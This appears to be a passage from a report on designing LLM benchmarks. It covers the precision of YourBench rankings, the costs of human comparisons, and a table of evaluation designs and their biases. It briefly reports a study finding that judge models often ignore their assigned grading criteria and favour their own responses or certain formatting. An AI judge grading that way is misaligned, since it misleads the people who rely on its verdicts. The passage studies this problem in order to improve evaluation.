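The models ranked second to fourth on YourBench are within 0.6 points of each other, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Using the same questions for every model makes the comparison more precise, but another set of questions could still easily change the order. Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match its subject scores. Using the printed averages would put Qwen2.5 7B second and lower the correlation to 0.93.

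Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30. The uneven changes in difficulty would lower this figure even if every ranking within a subject stayed the same, so it doesn't show that YourBench ranks models badly within each subject. YourBench evidently separates weak models from strong ones, but there is little evidence that it can rank models of similar ability.

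*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many judge models don't follow their assigned grading criteria, and that converting their verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which give each tested model a single number, hides the problem.

Evaluators should therefore report whether both rankings have the same winner, how often they agree on the order of models with similar scores, and the margin of error for each gap. They can also pay people to compare the top two models directly, without telling them which model wrote which response. If people really prefer one model 55% of the time, distinguishing this from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, which cost $1,000 to $1,500 at the label prices above.

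### Choosing a design for the task

The delays in the table below assume that the software already exists. The costs are the illustrative totals for 1,000 questions and 60 models.

| Design | Cost per round | Delay | Main bias | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New expert questions, code grading | $206,000–$217,000 | Months | Too many questions on the volunteers' subjects, and low scores for any models used as a filter | Expert knowledge with short answers, in occasional rounds |
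| Screened exam questions, judge with a key | $14,000–$30,000 | One to two months for a large bank, then days per round | High scores for models that trained on the public exams | Academic and professional knowledge |
| Model-written questions with a key, judge grading | $14,000–$29,000 | Days, mostly for human checks | Author self-bias from errors in the key | Frequent tests on new documents, with the author model left out of the ranking |
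| Model-written open questions, judge comparisons | $11,000–$50,000 | Days | Preference for certain formatting, lengths or the judge's own responses | Writing and advice, when the models differ clearly |
| Model-written open questions, human grading | $151,000–$237,000 | Two to three months | The graders' tastes, and questions that suit the author model | Writing and advice, when an important decision depends on the result |
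| Program-generated questions, code grading | $6,000–$27,000 | Hours, plus a few days for human checks | High scores for models that have learned the templates, and low scores for those that ignore the answer format | Calculation, code and logic |
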